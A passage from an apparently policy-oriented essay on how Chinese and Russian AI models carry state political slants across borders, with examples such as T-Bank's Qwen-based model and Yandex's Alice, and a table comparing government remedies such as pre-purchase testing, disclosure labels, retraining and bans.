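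Foreign access to Chinese models isn't guaranteed either. The Chinese government has discussed restricting it, according to Lingua Sinica. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) write in *Beyond DeepSeek* that Beijing's support for open weights has helped the models spread but may not last. If either happened, foreign developers could keep the weights they already had but might not get newer ones.

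### Russia as importer and exporter

Organisations in Russia also use Chinese models. Colville and colleagues cite a Russian research firm's estimate that these are the models deployed most often there. Western sanctions make free model weights especially attractive in Russia. The Russian bank T-Bank, for example, built its T-pro 2.0 model on the Chinese model Qwen3.

Russia's AI law lets a "national" model include openly licensed foreign parts, so a model that Alibaba trained to satisfy Chinese rules could later face a test of Russian values. On some subjects, the model could pass without any change to its Chinese training. For example, the Russian government also regards Taiwan as part of China, so Russian officials would have no reason to object to a model that repeats Beijing's position on the island.

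The two governments' accounts of their shared past are harder to reconcile. In treaties of 1858 and 1860, the Qing dynasty gave Russia a huge territory that includes the site of Vladivostok. Chinese official histories call these treaties unequal and forced, while Russian accounts tend to present them as an ordinary border settlement. In 1969 Soviet and Chinese troops fought over a river island that Russians call Damansky and Chinese call Zhenbao, and each side blamed the other.

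These disputes would be a good test of how much of Qwen3 remains in T-pro. Researchers could ask both models about the treaties and the island in Russian and in Chinese. If T-pro gave the Russian account in Russian and the Chinese account in Chinese, its training would have hidden the Chinese slant in Russian without removing it, much as NurAI's training seems to have done in one language.

There is much less evidence on Russian models abroad. Sberbank has published the weights of GigaChat 3, so developers in any country can build on them. Their products would not have any filter that Sberbank applies to its own service, but they would still have the occasional pro-Russian slant that turned up in Iva's informal test.

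Yandex may matter more, because it offers its services in several countries where many people speak Russian, including Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan. Its assistant, Alice, gave Samokhodskyi pro-Kremlin answers in Russian. Researchers could easily check whether users in Almaty get the same answers, and the results would show more about Russia's influence through AI than download counts would.

### What governments have done about imported models

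Governments have four main remedies. Each has some precedent, though most of the decisions in the table had aims other than correcting answers about history.

| Remedy | A government decision | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before purchase | Russia plans to test models against its "traditional values" from March 2027, before they can qualify for reserved state uses | Languages and subjects that the tester leaves out |
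| Disclosure | China requires products that call an already filed model to show users its name and filing number | How the named model behaves |
| Retraining | Japan's economy ministry gave Abeja 100 million yen to develop new models | Restrictions that the developer didn't look for |
| Bans | In February 2025, Taiwan barred public agencies from using DeepSeek, and Australia ordered it off government devices | Other companies' products with the same weights inside |

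Bans are the bluntest of these. Taiwan and Australia both cited security, and banning an app keeps officials from entering government information into a Chinese company's service. It does much less to protect them from slanted answers, because a civil servant who can't open DeepSeek might still use another company's chatbot built on DeepSeek's weights.

A ban on every product that contains Chinese model weights would close that gap, but it would be hard to enforce because many Chinese licences don't require developers to name the model they started from. It would also remove useful products along with harmful ones. According to Luria, committees of the US House of Representatives are investigating Airbnb, Cursor and the delivery company DoorDash over their use of Chinese models.

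Disclosing whose model a product uses would take little effort and would make the other remedies easier to apply. The European Union's AI Act generally requires companies to tell people that they are talking to an AI system, but not whose model it uses. Colville and colleagues regard this as a serious gap, since Europeans could get official Chinese narratives from a chatbot with a local name. China's own rules for products built on filed models are stricter on this point.

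A label disclosing a product's underlying model would need to name the exact version, because "Built on Qwen" could mean the 2.5 model that describes the Tiananmen massacre or a newer one that won't. Most users still wouldn't know what the version implied, so the label would mainly help auditors, journalists and buyers, who could look up that version's test results.

Retraining helps when it targets the political restrictions and someone checks the result. Without those steps, a model can end up like Abeja's, which Japan funded as part of an effort to get better Japanese models and which sided with Beijing on islands that Japan controls. A ministry that funds such work could require a test of the finished model at little extra cost. It would also have to accept that the test might turn up answers its own politicians dislike. Otherwise, the work could produce another model that won't discuss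 the prime minister.

Testing before purchase looks like the best of the four options for schools, libraries, broadcasters and ministries, where wrong answers about history do the most harm. The American order of July 2025 already makes historical accuracy a condition of federal purchases, though it doesn't single out foreign models. Buyers should test the product as users will get it, with its search engine and instructions, because Kimi's weights and website gave very different answers.

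The choice of test languages matters just as much. GLM-5 failed on 8% of CEIAS's most sensitive topics in English and 62% in Mandarin. A school in Singapore that tested it only in English would probably approve it, and pupils who used it in Mandarin would then encounter far more failures than the school's test had found.
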